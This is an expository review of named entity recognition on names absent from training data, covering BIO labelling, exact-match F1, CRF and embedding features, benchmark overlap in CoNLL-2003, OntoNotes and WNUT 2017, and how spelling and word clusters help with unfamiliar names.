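# Named entity recognition on unseen entities: how features generalise and how they mislead

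## Named entity recognition and the evidence a model uses

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and assigning each one a type, such as person, location or organisation. Search engines, question-answering systems and programs that build databases from news stories depend on it. Most research systems learn the task from annotated text, in which people have marked every name and its type by hand. Commercial systems often combine lists and hand-written rules with some machine learning, as Jurafsky and Martin note in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

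People keep coining names, and any annotated text contains only a small part of them. In *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, Sutton and McCallum (2010) say the central difficulty of named entity recognition is that many names are too rare to appear even in a large training set. A system has to label such a name from its spelling, the surrounding words or knowledge gained elsewhere, and it does so less accurately than for names in the training set.

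A mention is a stretch of text that names an entity, together with the entity's type. Its surface form is the string as written. An unseen entity is a mention whose surface form does not occur as an entity in the annotated training data.

### Labelling one sentence

Most systems treat NER as a matter of giving every word one label. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the usual scheme, called BIO, with a sentence about an airline:

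| Jane | Villanueva | of | United | Airlines | Holding | discussed | the | Chicago | route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-LOC | O |

B marks the first word of a mention, I marks any later word inside it, and O marks a word outside all mentions. The ending of a B or I label gives the type: PER for person, ORG for organisation, or LOC for location. With *n* types there are 2*n* + 1 labels, so these three types need seven.

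Each label gives both a mention's span (where it begins and ends) and its type. Finding the span can be hard because names contain other names. *New York* is a location, but in *New York Times* the same two words are part of an organisation's name, so their labels depend on the word that follows. Choosing the type can be hard even when the span is obvious. Jurafsky and Martin give four sentences in which the span is the single word *Washington* and only the rest of the sentence determines its type: a man born into slavery, a team leading two games to one, the city where Blair arrives, and a government passing a seatbelt law.

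### Precision, recall and F1

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, set out the usual scoring rule. A predicted mention is correct only if it matches the annotated one exactly, in span and in type. Precision (*P*) is the share of the predicted mentions that are correct. Recall (*R*) is the share of the annotated mentions that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

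$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a system labels *Jane Villanueva* as a person, misses *United Airlines Holding*, and labels *Chicago* as an organisation. It has predicted two mentions, one of them correct, so precision is 1/2. The sentence contains three mentions and the system got one right, so recall is 1/3. F1 is 0.40.

The wrong type for *Chicago* lowers the score more than the missed airline does. The missed airline lowers only recall. The wrong type lowers recall, because the true location is still missing, and also precision, because the system has predicted a mention that does not exist. Had the system left *Chicago* unlabelled, precision would have been 1 and F1 would have been 0.50. Under this rule a wrong type is worse than no answer, which matters for any feature that pushes a model toward the wrong type. A wrong boundary also lowers both precision and recall. For example,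 labelling *Jane* alone as a person gets no credit.

Some studies count differently. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, score single words, so *Jane* alone would earn partial credit, and their F1 figures are not directly comparable with exact-match figures. Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, report ordinary F1 and a second version that counts each pair of surface form and type once. If half the locations in a test set are *London*, a system that always gets *London* right does well on ordinary F1, but the second version counts *London* only once.

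### Evidence in the name and evidence around it

Agarwal and colleagues use the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917" to show what evidence a reader or a model could use to recognise a person's name. *Nicholas* is a common first name, and the capitalised word after it ends in *-ov*, as many Slavic surnames do. Only a person can abdicate a throne, so the words before *abdicated* must name a person, even if the reader has never seen the name. Linguists call this limit on what a verb's subject can be a selectional restriction.

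The first two clues are in the name, and the clue from the verb is outside it. Agarwal and colleagues credit this distinction to McDonald, who argued in 1993 that a system needs both internal evidence, from the name, and external evidence, from its context. A feature is any property of the input that a model uses as evidence. Lexical features are properties of the name, such as its words, spelling and capitalisation, while contextual features are properties of the surrounding words.

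Some of these clues generalise more widely than others. The word *Nicholas* helps with *Nicholas Romanov* even if the full name is unseen, provided the training data contains another Nicholas. The ending *-ov* helps even with surnames that are not in the training data. The verb helps with any name, but only in sentences that contain such a verb. Agarwal and colleagues call such sentences constraining contexts, and their examples include "My name is X" for a person, "The flight to X leaves in two hours" for a location and "The CEO of X resigned" for an organisation. Many sentences constrain the entity type very little. In "Everyone was talking about X", X could be a singer, a city or a bank, so a model has to rely on the name alone.

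In systems with hand-written features, a programmer turns such clues into yes-or-no tests. Jurafsky and Martin list the typical ones: the identity of the word and its neighbours, prefixes and suffixes of up to four letters, part of speech, and word shape, which replaces each capital with X and each lower-case letter with x. For *L'Occitane* the shape is X'Xxxxxxxx and the suffixes run from *e* to *tane*, so a system has some evidence even if the name appears in no list or training sentence. Another common test is whether the word appears in a gazetteer, a list of known names of one type. Gazetteers are useful but can mislead. In Jurafsky and Martin's version of the airline sentence, the list of locations contains both *Chicago* and *Villanueva*, but *Villanueva* is a surname here.

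In *Early Results for Named Entity Recognition with Conditional Random Fields*, McCallum and Li (2003) used a large collection of such tests, based on the word itself, 16 patterns of capitals and digits, and dozens of word lists. They applied every test to the current word and to the two words on either side, so a surname test is a lexical feature when applied to the current word and a contextual feature when applied to the next one. They also expanded their lists automatically from web pages. Starting from *Arnold Palmer* in the training data, the method collected other golfers, including *Tiger Woods*, a name that would be hard to recognise without a list because both words are ordinary English.

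### How a model adds up the evidence

The hidden Markov model, an older sequence model, relies only on each word's identity. Sutton and McCallum point out that identity is uninformative for a word that never occurred in training. The conditional random field (CRF) became a standard NER model largely because it accepts any number of features, including overlapping ones, without modelling how they depend on each other.

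A CRF gives a probability to each complete sequence of labels *Y* for a sentence *X*. In Jurafsky and Martin's notation:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z(X)} \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(X, Y)\right), \qquad F_k(X, Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(y_{i-1}, y_i, X, i)$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is a single feature, which usually has the value 1 if its condition holds at position *i* and 0 if it does not. One such feature might be "the word ends in *-ov* and its label is I-PER". *F<sub>k</sub>* counts how often the condition holds in the sentence, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of the feature. The model multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the products and takes the exponential. It then divides by a normalising term, so that the probabilities of all possible label sequences sum to 1:

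$$Z(X) = \sum_{Y'} \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(X, Y')\right)$$

With seven words in the Romanov sentence and seven possible labels for each, the sum covers 7<sup>7</sup>, or 823,543, label sequences. A feature in a linear-chain CRF can depend on the whole sentence but on only two labels, the current one and the one before. Dynamic programming can therefore compute the sum, and find the most probable sequence, by working along the sentence one pair of neighbouring labels at a time.

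A feature's weight measures how strongly the feature supports the label it contains. A positive weight raises the probability of every label sequence in which the feature is active, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero leaves it unchanged. In McCallum and Li's example, a feature that is active when a word on a list of countries is labelled as a location should have a positive weight. If two label sequences differ only in that a feature with weight *w* is active one more time in the first, the first is *e<sup>w</sup>* times as probable as the second.

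In an example with invented weights, the word *Nicholas* with the label B-PER has weight 2.0, the ending *-ov* with I-PER has weight 1.5, and a following *abdicated* with I-PER has weight 1.0. The reading of *Nicholas Romanov* as a person then scores 4.5. The reading as an organisation scores 0.5, from a feature that links two capitalised words in a row to organisations. If everything else is equal, the person reading is *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as probable. If *Nicholas* is replaced with a first name that never occurred in training, the new name's word feature has no learned weight, and the person reading falls to 2.5. The ending and the verb still make it *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7, times as probable as the organisation reading.

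Training sets the weights to make the annotated labels as probable as possible. Each weight therefore reflects what was usual in the training text, and it can favour the wrong label for a particular name.

### From hand-written to learned features

A CRF can weigh only the features that people define for it. McCallum and Li used an algorithm to choose useful combinations of features, but a person still had to write the basic ones. Later systems learn the features as well as their weights.

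Word embeddings were the first widely used step. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm computes it from large amounts of unannotated text, so that words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. Agarwal and colleagues cite an example from Collobert and colleagues (2011): with embeddings from a small annotated corpus, the nearest words to *france* included *persuade* and *blackstock*, and with embeddings from Wikipedia and Reuters news they were *austria*, *belgium*, *germany* and *italy*. If the annotated data contain *France* as a location, a model that has learned to label *France* from its embedding will treat *Austria* in much the same way, even with no annotated example of *Austria*. An embedding of this kind is a lexical feature, so *Washington* has the same one in every sentence. To add context, many systems of the 2010s passed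 the embeddings through a recurrent network, which processes the sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary, and then used a CRF to choose the labels.

Encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produce a different vector for a word in each sentence, so *Washington* before *passed a law* has a different vector from *Washington* after *arrived in*. The vector for an unfamiliar name therefore carries some information about its context. The network first trains on a large body of plain text, mainly by predicting words that have been blanked out. Developers then add a small layer that outputs NER labels and continue training the whole network on annotated sentences, a step called fine-tuning. BERT also splits rare words into shorter pieces, so it can use a word's ending as evidence even if nobody wrote a test for endings. However, developers can no longer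 read off the reasons for a label, because one vector mixes the name and its context. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two mathematically and found no good way to do it, so they replaced the name with a meaningless placeholder at test time and checked what the model could still infer.

Text-generating language models do not use a fixed layer of labels. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes how the model receives an instruction and a sentence, then writes an answer that contains the mentions and their types. It may repeat the sentence with the names marked, as in `[Nicholas Romanov PER] abdicated the throne in 1917`, or produce a list in a data format such as JSON. A list sorted by type does not record where in the sentence a repeated name stood, and a format with character positions requires the model to count characters. Written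 output can also express a name inside another name, which a single BIO label per word cannot. The user may describe the types in the instruction, add a few solved examples, or fine-tune the model on annotated text. In each case the features come from pretraining on text that contained many names, so a name missing from the annotated data may still have appeared in the pretraining text.

### The corpora

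Five collections of annotated text supply most of the evidence on unseen entities.

- MUC-7 is the last of the Message Understanding Conference evaluations, a series that introduced the NER task in 1995 with persons, locations and organisations in newswire, according to Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*.
- CoNLL-2003 has English text from Reuters news stories of 1996 and German text from a 1992 newspaper, with persons, locations, organisations and a class for miscellaneous names.
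- ACE 2005 contains about 1,800 files of mixed genres in English, Arabic and Chinese, as Walker (2006) records in *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus*, with seven entity types that include vehicles and weapons.
- OntoNotes 5.0, which Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues released in 2013 as *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, ranges from newswire and weblogs to telephone calls and religious texts, with 18 types.
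- WNUT 2017 consists of social-media posts and comments with six types, and its organisers threw out development and test texts containing any name annotated in the training set.

Corpora define entity types differently. A country is a geo-political entity in ACE and OntoNotes but a location in CoNLL-2003, so a model trained on one corpus and tested on another can score lower just because the definitions differ. To compare corpora, Augenstein and colleagues merge geo-political entities and facilities into locations, keep persons and organisations, and treat all other types as non-entities.

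## What counts as an unseen entity, and how far accuracy falls

To measure how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar names, researchers split the mentions in a test set into those that also occur in the training data and those that do not, then score the two groups separately. The result depends on what they count as an occurrence. They must decide whether *Leeds* the football club counts as seen when the training data contains only *Leeds* the city, and whether *Maria Novak* counts when it contains only *Maria Keller*, which shares one of the name's two words.

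### Three definitions of unseen

Augenstein and colleagues compare surface forms and nothing else, so a name counts as seen whatever its type was in the training data.

Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) also take entity type into account in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*. They call a mention an exact match if it has the same string and type as a training mention. A partial match shares at least one word with a training mention of the same type, not counting stop words such as *of* and *the*. They call every other mention new.

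Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR* (Tough Mentions Recall), likewise call a mention seen only if both its string and its type match a mention in the training data. They divide the rest into Unseen-Type mentions, whose string occurs as a mention in the training data but never with that type, and Unseen-Tokens mentions, whose string never occurs there as a mention.

Suppose a training set contains only three mentions: *Leeds* as a location, *Maria Keller* as a person and *Northern Bank* as an organisation. Five test mentions then fall into these groups:

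| Test mention | By surface form | By exact, partial or new | By tokens and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leeds*, the city | seen | exact match | Seen |
| *Leeds*, the football club | seen | new | Unseen-Type |
| *Maria Novak*, a person | unseen | partial match | Unseen-Tokens |
| *Keller Tools*, a company | unseen | new | Unseen-Tokens |
| *Tavrin*, a village | unseen | new | Unseen-Tokens |

The football club *Leeds* is classified differently in each column. By surface form it counts as seen, although *Leeds* appears in the training data only with the wrong type. Taillé and colleagues group it with *Tavrin*, which doesn't appear in the training data at all. Only Tu and Lignos put names like *Leeds* in a separate group. No definition separates *Keller Tools* from *Tavrin*, yet *Keller* has occurred only as part of a person's name and may bias a model toward that type. Taillé and colleagues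 and Tu and Lignos both require the same case, so *LEEDS* in a headline would not match *Leeds*.

All three definitions concern names, but an unseen name may refer to something that appears in the training data under another name. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) compares training and test data both by string and by concept identifier, a code for the thing a name refers to. It measures overlap as the number of distinct items found in both parts divided by the number found in either. For CellLink, a biomedical corpus, overlap is 9.1% for exact strings and 40.6% for identifiers, so many concepts in the test data occur in training under another name.

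### Unseen names and unseen types

Research on "zero-shot" NER usually deals with unseen entity types. The model is given the name or description of a type and has to find mentions of it without any annotated examples. Either the type or the name can be new without the other. For example, a model trained on *Danube* as a location has seen the name but not the type when a user asks it to find rivers. When it has to label *Tavrin* as a person, location or organisation, only the name is new.

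*PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of biomedical articles on prion diseases, shows roughly how far accuracy falls when a model has no annotated examples of the entity types. On the dataset's broader set of types, excluding mentions with a more complicated structure, the best zero-shot model reached an F1 of 71.4, against 81.9 for the best model trained on the dataset. The gap does not measure how well either model recognises unfamiliar names, because both scores include familiar and unfamiliar names.

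### Seen and unseen names in seven corpora

Augenstein and colleagues made the broadest comparison by surface form, using systems from 2005 to 2011. They used MUC-7, CoNLL-2003, ACE, OntoNotes and three collections of tweets (MSM 2013, Ritter and UMBC). They divided ACE and OntoNotes by genre, which gave 19 test sets in all. They trained a separate model on each training portion.

Two of the three systems are CRFs. CRFSuite used only features from the training text, namely the words up to two positions away, word shape, prefixes and suffixes. Stanford NER used a richer set that its developers had tuned on CoNLL-2003. The third, SENNA, is a neural network that relies on word embeddings and gazetteers. Its embeddings were trained partly on the Reuters collection that also supplied the CoNLL-2003 texts, which gives it an advantage on that corpus.

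The table shows Stanford NER's recall on the two groups of names and its F1 on all names for eight of the test sets. The last column is for the memorisation baseline, a much simpler tagger.

| Test set | Unseen share | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | F1, all names | Memorisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL Test A | 35% | 97.3 | 81.8 | 92.2 | 45.1 |
| OntoNotes newswire | 45% | 94.0 | 65.8 | 82.8 | 34.9 |
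| CoNLL Test B | 50% | 94.1 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 32.3 |
| MSM 2013 tweets | 69% | 78.2 | 54.3 | 70.3 | 11.4 |
| MUC-7 Test | 72% | 92.5 | 37.2 | 60.1 | 27.3 |
| Ritter tweets | 75% | 79.6 | 19.5 | 48.6 | 23.3 |
| ACE weblogs | 85% | 77.7 | 12.8 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| UMBC tweets | 93% | 53.8 | 12.5 | 23.9 | 9.9 |

Averaged over all 19 test sets, Stanford NER found 78% of the seen names and 40% of the unseen ones, while CRFSuite found 67% and 37%. SENNA's averages are unreliable because its published scores on unseen names in OntoNotes and MSM repeat Stanford NER's scores on seen names, apparently through a copying error. The average gap in F1 is about 17 points according to the article's conclusion, but 35 for Stanford NER and 29 for CRFSuite according to its table of results.

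Precision for the seen and unseen groups excludes false alarms on ordinary words, so it covers only predictions on real names. The published precision and recall imply that Stanford NER made 373 predictions on the 621 unseen names in MUC-7 Test, of which 231 were correct. The other 142 had the wrong type or boundaries, and roughly 250 names got no label. On the 241 seen names, it made only five wrong predictions. Missing the name was the most common failure on unseen names, but wrong labels also rose, from 2% of seen names to 23% of unseen names. Under the exact-match rule, a wrong label lowers the score more than a missing one.

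The ACE Usenet discussions are the only exception to the pattern. Stanford NER found none of their 40 seen names and five of their 274 unseen ones. Augenstein and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since most of the seen names had a different label in training. Like the football club, these names count as seen under a definition based on surface form. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the system found almost no unseen names either. It had only 354 training mentions to learn from, in text where about one word in a hundred belongs to a name.

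Recall on unseen names ranges from 82% on CoNLL Test A to 2% on the Usenet discussions, so other factors also affect how hard a name is to recognise. A model trained on MUC-7 has far fewer examples to generalise from than one trained on CoNLL-2003, with 552 training mentions against about 20,000. Unseen names also have more features that never occurred in training.

The comparison is also weakened by differences in the kinds of names that are seen and unseen. In the corrected version of CoNLL-2003 that Tu and Lignos used, 85% of person mentions are unseen, compared with only 18% of location mentions. Some of the accuracy gap may come from such differences rather than from absence from the training data. An experiment that kept the sentence and swapped the name would separate the two effects.

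### Why a memorisation baseline predicts scores

The memorisation baseline stores every string that the annotators marked as a name, together with its most frequent label. At test time it looks up each string and copies the label. If both *New York* and *New York City* are stored, it uses the longer match. Under the annotation rules, *Google* can be a company, or not an entity when it means the search engine. The baseline always picks whichever was more common in training.

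Such a tagger cannot find an unseen name, so its recall cannot exceed mention coverage, the share of test mentions that also occur in training. In UMBC, coverage is 7% (13 of 189 mentions), and the baseline labels ten of those 13 correctly. The baseline often falls well short of the limit. In CoNLL Test B, half the mentions are seen, but it labels only 23% of all mentions correctly.

A learned system can do better on both groups of names, but coverage affects its score in the same direction. If *u* is the unseen share, overall recall is

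$$R = (1-u)\,R_{\text{seen}} + u\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

For Stanford NER on MUC-7 Test, this gives an overall recall of 0.28 × 92.5 + 0.72 × 37.2, or about 53%. If only 35% of the names had been unseen, as in CoNLL Test A, the same recall on each group would have given 73% overall. A corpus that repeats its names therefore raises the scores of both the lookup table and the trained model.

The scores published by Augenstein and colleagues only partly support their claim that memorisation "consistently" predicts system performance. Across the 19 test sets, the memorisation baseline's F1 has a correlation of 0.58 with Stanford NER's F1. The share of unseen entities predicts Stanford NER's F1 better, with a correlation of −0.75. The baseline can also be a poor predictor for a particular corpus. It scores 38 on ACE newswire and only 11 on the MSM tweets, yet Stanford NER does better on the tweets,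 scoring 70 compared with 51 on ACE newswire.

Other properties of a corpus predict scores about as well as memorisation does. In the same study, Stanford NER's F1 has a correlation of 0.57 with tag density, the share of words that belong to a name. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) reports correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 between F1 and a related measure of density, for two neural models and 23 subsets of the WNUT 2017 training data. Overlap was not among the six properties it compared, so its results don't show whether density or overlap matters more. The size of the training set also complicates the comparison, because more annotated text gives a lookup table more names and a model more examples of contexts and spellings.

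The correlation is therefore good evidence that corpora with more repeated names are easier, but poor evidence that the systems work by looking names up. Augenstein and colleagues are inclined towards the lookup interpretation, attributing a large part of performance to "memorisation-like behaviour". However, Stanford NER found 79% of the unseen names in CoNLL Test B, and a lookup table would have found none. The gap in performance between seen and unseen names within each corpus is better evidence that the systems rely on familiar names.

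Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, found that the unseen share distinguishes CoNLL-2003 from the harder WNUT 2017 but barely predicts which individual texts within either corpus are hard. Its correlations with F1 within each corpus were below 0.17 in absolute value, and most were not statistically significant. Most of the texts were single sentences, where one mistake can change F1 a lot. Chaganti also did not fine-tune any of the models, so names absent from a corpus's training data were not necessarily newer to the models than names in it.

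### How overlap flatters a system

Taillé and colleagues counted how many test mentions in the two main English benchmarks, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, also occur in the training data. They mapped the OntoNotes entity types onto the four used in CoNLL-2003 for the count.

| Corpus and type | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, locations | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| CoNLL-2003, miscellaneous | 67% | 11% | 22% |
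| CoNLL-2003, organisations | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| CoNLL-2003, persons | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| **CoNLL-2003, all** | **52%** | **20%** | **28%** |
| OntoNotes, locations | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| OntoNotes, miscellaneous | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| OntoNotes, organisations | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| OntoNotes, persons | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| **OntoNotes, all** | **69%** | **20%** | **11%** |

More than half of the test mentions in CoNLL-2003 exactly match a training mention, and only about a quarter are new. The total unseen share varies little with the definition. Augenstein and colleagues count 50% of mentions as unseen, and Taillé and colleagues find that 48% are not exact matches. Chaganti counts strings that never occur as a training mention and finds 46%, as do Tu and Lignos. The definitions differ more on individual types and on names that change type.

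Using word vectors from BERT, the tagger of Taillé and colleagues reached an F1 on CoNLL-2003 of 95.7 for exact matches, 88.8 for partial matches and 82.2 for new mentions. Its overall score of 90.5 is an average dominated by the exact matches. On text with few familiar names, its score should be closer to the lower figures, even if the text otherwise resembles the Reuters stories. Taillé and colleagues consider the overlap in the benchmarks unrealistic because annotation is worthwhile only if the system then processes far more text than people annotated, and that text will contain many names the annotators never saw.

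Because of overlap, overall scores also hide differences between systems. Taillé and colleagues used OntoNotes to compare six kinds of word vector, from GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, to BERT. Overall scores were between 90.4 and 93.5. On exact matches, all six scored within one point of each other, but on new mentions they ranged from 63.8 for GloVe to 81.1 for BERT.

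### Names seen with another type

Tu and Lignos tested five neural systems from the late 2010s on their groups. They report only recall, because it is unclear which group a false alarm should count against. On the corrected CoNLL-2003, BERT found 92.4% of all mentions and 88.0% of those in the Unseen-Tokens group. Given the share of unseen mentions, its recall on seen ones works out to about 96%, roughly eight points higher. The gap for Stanford NER on the original Test B was fifteen points. On OntoNotes, BERT's recall fell from 89.8% overall to 81.1% on unseen strings.

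Every system did worst on the names that had occurred only with another type:

| System | Corrected CoNLL-2003: Unseen-Tokens | Corrected CoNLL-2003: Unseen-Type | CoNLL-2002 Spanish: Unseen-Tokens | CoNLL-2002 Spanish: Unseen-Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with letter-level vectors | 87.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 | 46.3 |
| Flair | 90.3 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 42.8 |
| BERT | 88.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

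Having learned *Newcastle* as a city seems to prepare a model worse for *Newcastle* the football team than having learned nothing about the name. In the Spanish data, BERT missed about half of such mentions but only 15% of the completely unfamiliar ones. The groups are tiny, however, with 85 Unseen-Type mentions in the English test set and about 64 in the Spanish one. That is under 2% of the total in each, so they hardly affect an overall score. Many are also teams with the names of cities, which may be hard for other reasons.

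Tu and Lignos also define type-confusable mentions, whose string occurs with more than one type in the test data, such as *Boston* for both a city and a baseball team. A tagger that always gives a string the same label must get some of these wrong. They make up 6.3% of English mentions and 10.7% of Spanish ones, but only 0.2% of Dutch ones. On the English set, BERT found 88.3% of them and Flair 88.5%, four to five points below their recall on all mentions.

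Newer models still do worse on unseen names than on seen ones. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, reports far higher recall on seen names for every model tested.

### A test set without familiar names

Derczynski and colleagues built WNUT 2017 so that systems could not benefit from overlap between the names in the training and test data. They reused 1,000 tweets from earlier work for training and collected new text from 2017 for development (YouTube comments) and testing (Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange). The test tweets came from the days around an avalanche in Italy and the Palm Sunday shootings, when people were likely to mention places that had rarely been in the news. They removed every text that contained a name from the training data, had three crowd workers annotate each remaining text, and corrected the annotations by hand. The test set has 1,287 texts and just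 over a thousand entity mentions.

Some of these are hard even for people. The organisers give the example of a tweet that asks about "kktny in 30 mins", in which experts struggle to recognise a name. Seven teams entered, with F1 scores from 26.3 to 41.9. When each pair of surface form and type counted only once, the best score fell to 40.2. The systems did well on common English first names but worse on names whose parts suggested a different type of entity, such as *Smith Tower* and *Crystal Palace*, where some systems took *Smith* and *Crystal* for people.

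Scores have risen since, though the conditions vary from study to study:

| System | CoNLL-2003 F1 | WNUT 2017 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best shared-task entry, 2017 | – | 41.9 |
| Tagger with BERT vectors, 2020 (WNUT types reduced to three) | 90.5 | 57.0 |
| Model trained on the human annotations, 2025 | 92.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, not fine-tuned, 2026 | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| GLiNER-large, not fine-tuned, 2026 | 73.9 | 59.9 |
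| Agreement among three larger language models, 2026 | 83.4 | 74.9 |

The 2020 figures are from Taillé and colleagues, and the 2025 figures are from *LLMs as Data Annotators*. The last three rows are Chaganti's and cover a sample of 300 sentences from each corpus, so the GLiNER-large figures have a margin of error of four or five points either way. GLiNER is a small encoder that accepts type names as input. The final row is for a panel of three models from different companies, where a mention counts if at least two of them marked it.

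Unseen names explain only part of the drop in scores from CoNLL-2003 to WNUT 2017. The two corpora also differ in genre, spelling, entity types and the amount of training data, and within WNUT 2017 the training tweets differ from much of the test text. Taillé and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they score new mentions separately in both corpora. A mention is new if it shares no word with a training mention of the same type. With BERT vectors, the tagger scored 82.2 on new mentions in CoNLL-2003 and 53.9 on those in WNUT 2017. Since the mentions are new in both corpora, something other than novelty must account for the 28-point difference.

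Results from the models without fine-tuning suggest that overlap explains part of the drop. Between CoNLL-2003 and WNUT 2017, the model trained on human annotations loses 37 points, GLiNER-large loses 14 and the panel loses about 8. Models that have never trained on the CoNLL-2003 annotations cannot benefit from names repeated between its training and test sets, or from its annotation habits, so they score lower on it. The panel's high score on WNUT 2017 calls for caution because a language model could have seen the names in pretraining. The organisers selected names that were new to a training set of old tweets, but by 2026 those names had been on the web for nine years.

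## How the form of a name helps with unseen entities

A name that never occurs in the training data usually has something in common with names that do. Augenstein and colleagues use *Xoxarle* as an example. Suppose the training data contains *Kenneth* and *Simone* but not *Xoxarle*. *Xoxarle* has the same shape as *Kenneth*, a capital followed by six lower-case letters, and the same last letter as *Simone*. A model with features for shape and last letter can therefore apply the weights it learned from those names to *Xoxarle*. If no word in the training data begins with X, the feature "first letter is X" has no learned weight and contributes nothing. Of the three features of this unseen entity, only the first letter is an unseen feature, meaning one that occurs in the test data but not in the training data.

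Augenstein and colleagues measured the share of Stanford NER's features that were unseen, for both the seen and unseen names in each corpus. Unseen names had more unseen features and lower F1 (one bullet in the article's summary has this the wrong way round). Within either group, though, corpora with more familiar features did not reliably have a higher F1. Stanford NER also often beat CRFSuite even though fewer of its features had occurred in training. It matters which features a new name shares with old ones, and a simple count treats them all alike. A last letter *e* is compatible with almost any type, while an ending such as *-ov* strongly suggests a person.

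### Capital letters and spelling

In English, capitals are the most obvious clue that a word belongs to a name. *On the Strength of Character Language Models for Multilingual Named Entity Recognition* (Yu, Mayhew and colleagues, 2018) reports that labelling every capitalised word in CoNLL-2003 as part of a name gives an F1 of 79.5, counted word by word and ignoring entity type. Labelling the words that appear in names in the training data gives only 43.4. But Arabic, Hindi and many other languages don't have capitals.

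A word's spelling also helps show whether it is a name. Most English speakers would guess that *hoekstenberger* is a name and *abstractually* is not, although Yu and colleagues made up both words. To test whether a model can do the same, they trained one letter-based model on a list of name words and another on a list of ordinary words. Each model estimates the probability of a letter from the letters just before it. They classify a test word as part of a name if the name model gives its letters a higher probability than the ordinary-word model does.

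This method uses no context, yet it reached an F1 of 92.8 in English, against 96.5 for a full NER system. Across seven other languages it averaged 70.5, compared with 76.8 and 83.8 for two full systems. These scores include familiar words, so they overstate how well spelling works for new ones. A more direct test was to add the spelling model's prediction to an existing tagger as a feature. F1 on unseen names rose from 25.0 to 32.0 in Arabic and from 42.7 to 48.4 in Amharic, but it rose by less than a point in English and fell by three points in Tagalog.

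A name's spelling is also evidence of its type. In *Named Entity Recognition with Character-Level Models* (2003), Klein, Smarr and colleagues built a classifier whose only feature was the whole word, and its F1 on the CoNLL-2003 development set was 52.3. When they made every string of letters inside the word a feature, with markers for the word's start and end, F1 rose to 73.1. Locations improved from 41.0 to 81.0 and persons from 60.1 to 77.2, but organisations fell from 60.4 to 59.1, possibly because many of their names consist of ordinary words.

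Klein and colleagues also published the weights that a fuller version of their model gave to *Grace* in the phrase *at Grace Road*. An initial *G* adds 0.45 to the score for a person, an initial *Gra* adds another 0.28, and the ending *ce* subtracts 0.38. The feature for the whole word adds just 0.03, so most of the name's evidence comes from pieces that other names share. An unseen name beginning with *Gra* would get the same 0.45 and 0.28. Together, all the beginnings and endings add 0.24 to the score for a person and subtract 0.06 from the score for a location. The model still correctly labels *Grace* as part of a location, because the word *at* and other contextual features outweigh the spelling.

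### Shared words, clusters and embeddings

New names often reuse whole words, which helps explain why the tagger of Taillé and colleagues did better on partial matches than on entirely new names.

A model can also transfer evidence between words that share no letters, provided they appear in similar contexts in unannotated text. An early method was word clustering. In 2004, Miller, Guinness and Zamanian, in *Name Tagging with Word Clusters and Discriminative Training*, applied a clustering algorithm to about 100 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. The algorithm arranges the vocabulary in a binary tree, so that words with similar neighbours end up on nearby branches. The path from the root to a word, with 0 for each left turn and 1 for each right turn, becomes the word's code:

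| Word | Path through the tree |
|---|---|
| *Nike* | 1011 0111 0010 0101 0111 00 |
| *Microsoft* | 1011 0111 0010 0101 1000 |
| *genus* | 1011 0111 0010 0101 0111 1111 |
| *Kenneth* | 1011 1001 0000 0000 1100 |

The tagger has separate features for the first 8, 12, 16 and 20 digits of the code. Suppose the annotated text labels *Nike* as an organisation but does not contain *Microsoft*. Their codes share the first 16 digits, so three of the four weights learned from *Nike* also apply to *Microsoft*. None apply to *Kenneth*, because its code differs within the first eight digits. The features can also mislead, because the ordinary word *genus* shares all four with *Nike*.

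Miller and colleagues' tagger reached an F1 above 90 with 50,000 annotated words, while an older hidden Markov model needed 150,000. The gain came from the clusters, since the tagger did no better than the older model without them. The clusters still helped with a million annotated words, with an F1 of 96.1 against 94.7.

Embeddings serve the same purpose but use degrees of similarity instead of branches. *Robust Lexical Features for Improved Neural Network Named-Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar and Langlais, 2018) computes embeddings for words and 120 entity types together. The training text contained Wikipedia sentences and a copy of each in which the type replaced the name, so "Obama had won" also appeared as "/person/politician had won". A type's embedding therefore reflects the contexts in which its names occur, and its similarity to a word's embedding measures how well the word fits the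 type. The string *dammstadt* occurred only five times in the annotated Wikipedia text, but its closest type was city. For *Hilton*, the closest types were hotel, restaurant and actor, in that order.

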